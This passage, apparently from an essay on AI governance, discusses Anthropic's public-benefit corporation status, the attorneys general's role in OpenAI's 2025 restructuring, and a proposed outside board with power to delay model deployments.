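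Anthropic is also a *public-benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce it. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even they would find it hard to prove a breach, because directors have wide discretion in how they balance the two aims.

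OpenAI's history shows that an outside enforcer can prevent a developer from rewriting its founding promises on its own. OpenAI began as a charity, which state attorneys general can supervise. When it reorganised its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions, including one that let the charity keep the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI still got most of what it wanted.

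The *Enlightened Absolutists* essay proposes that Anthropic give an outside board of five to seven people access to its safety tests and internal discussions. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. A contract would stop Anthropic from unilaterally dismissing the board or changing its powers. Competitors might refuse to follow, so the essay suggests that Anthropic could make its promise conditional on theirs. However, an agreement to accept delays together could raise the same antitrust problems as any coordinated pause.

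Such a board would come closer to what Großmann-Doerth wanted than a document the company can rewrite, even though the state would not appoint its members. Its value would depend heavily on how the contract defined "deployment". If the word covered only public releases, a developer could use its best model for its own research while the board examined a weaker one.
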